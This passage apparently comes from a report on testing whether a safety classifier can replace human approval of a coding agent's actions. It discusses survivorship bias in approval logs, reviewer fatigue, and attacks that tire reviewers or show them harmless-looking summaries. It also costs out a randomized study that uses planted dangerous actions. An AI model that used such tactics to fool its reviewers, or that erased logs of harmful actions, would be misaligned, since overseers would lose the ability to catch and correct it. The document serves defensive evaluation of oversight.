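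Approval logs cannot replace random assignment, partly because of survivorship bias. They cover only the users who still answer prompts. Suppose 90 of 100 users approve out of habit and catch 14% of dangerous actions, while the other ten catch 90%. The average is 22%. If 60 of the habitual approvers then move to auto mode, the average among the remaining users rises to 33%, although nobody has become more careful. Logs also miss some of the worst sessions, since an agent that wipes a disk may erase the log too.

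Even a perfect trial describes only the period when it ran. Anthropic promotes auto mode for leaving agents running longer, and users with it enabled complete more work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to do less of it. It also cites Google DeepMind's warning about attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

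These changes can increase harm even if the classifier still catches 83% of dangerous actions. Suppose it misses 17 of 100 dangerous actions, and developers notice and undo a third of those, leaving about 11 harms. A year later, the agent does twice as much work in the same time, so the classifier misses 34. Developers have stopped reading the agent's output closely and undo only a tenth of the missed actions, leaving about 31 harms.

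The company should therefore set an expiry date for the result, perhaps six months, and repeat the test sooner if the classifier, its rules or the agent changes. In the meantime, it can keep running planted tests at a low rate. The repeat should also include people who have used auto mode for months and then suddenly face a prompt.

### One complete study

Suppose a company has 500 developers who use a coding agent, and it wants to know whether the classifier can replace both ordinary and careful approval. It randomly assigns 125 developers to each of the four live arms and simulates the no-check arm by replay. Over 20 working days, each developer's agent makes about 2,000 requests that would trigger a prompt under manual approval. Each developer also gets five planted dangers and five harmless twins, so dangers make up about one request in 400.

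Every arm receives the same 625 dangerous actions, each shown to one developer per arm, and the classifier judges all of them again offline. The main test is whether the classifier is no more than five points worse than careful review. Secondary measures include the catch rate of ordinary manual approval, false blocks in every arm, time spent, and how much work the agents complete. All the hours below are guesses.

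| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write 625 dangerous actions with a harmless twin for each, at an hour per pair | 625 |
| Have three experts label all 1,250, at five minutes each | 313 |
| Build the planting software and the imitation services for replay | 480 |
| Have the careful group read 250,000 requests, at 20 seconds each | 1,389 |
| Interrupt the three human groups with 3,750 planted requests, at two minutes each | 125 |
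| Handle registration, ethics review and analysis | 300 |
| Total | 3,232 |

At $100 an hour, the study costs about $323,000 plus model fees. More than 40% of that pays for careful reading, so a company could save money by testing careful review only on the production commands where it would use it. It should also run a small pilot first, because the sample size assumes that careful reviewers catch 90%. If they and the classifier both catch 75%, a study of this size has only about an even chance of reaching a clear answer.

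A company that only wants to know whether the classifier beats its developers' current habits can spend far less. Planting one dangerous action for each of 100 developers would be enough. If they caught 14 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 9% to 22%, which is precise enough if the classifier catches more than 80 of the same 100. Writing and labelling the actions, building simple software to plant them and analysing the results might take 490 hours, or about $49,000.
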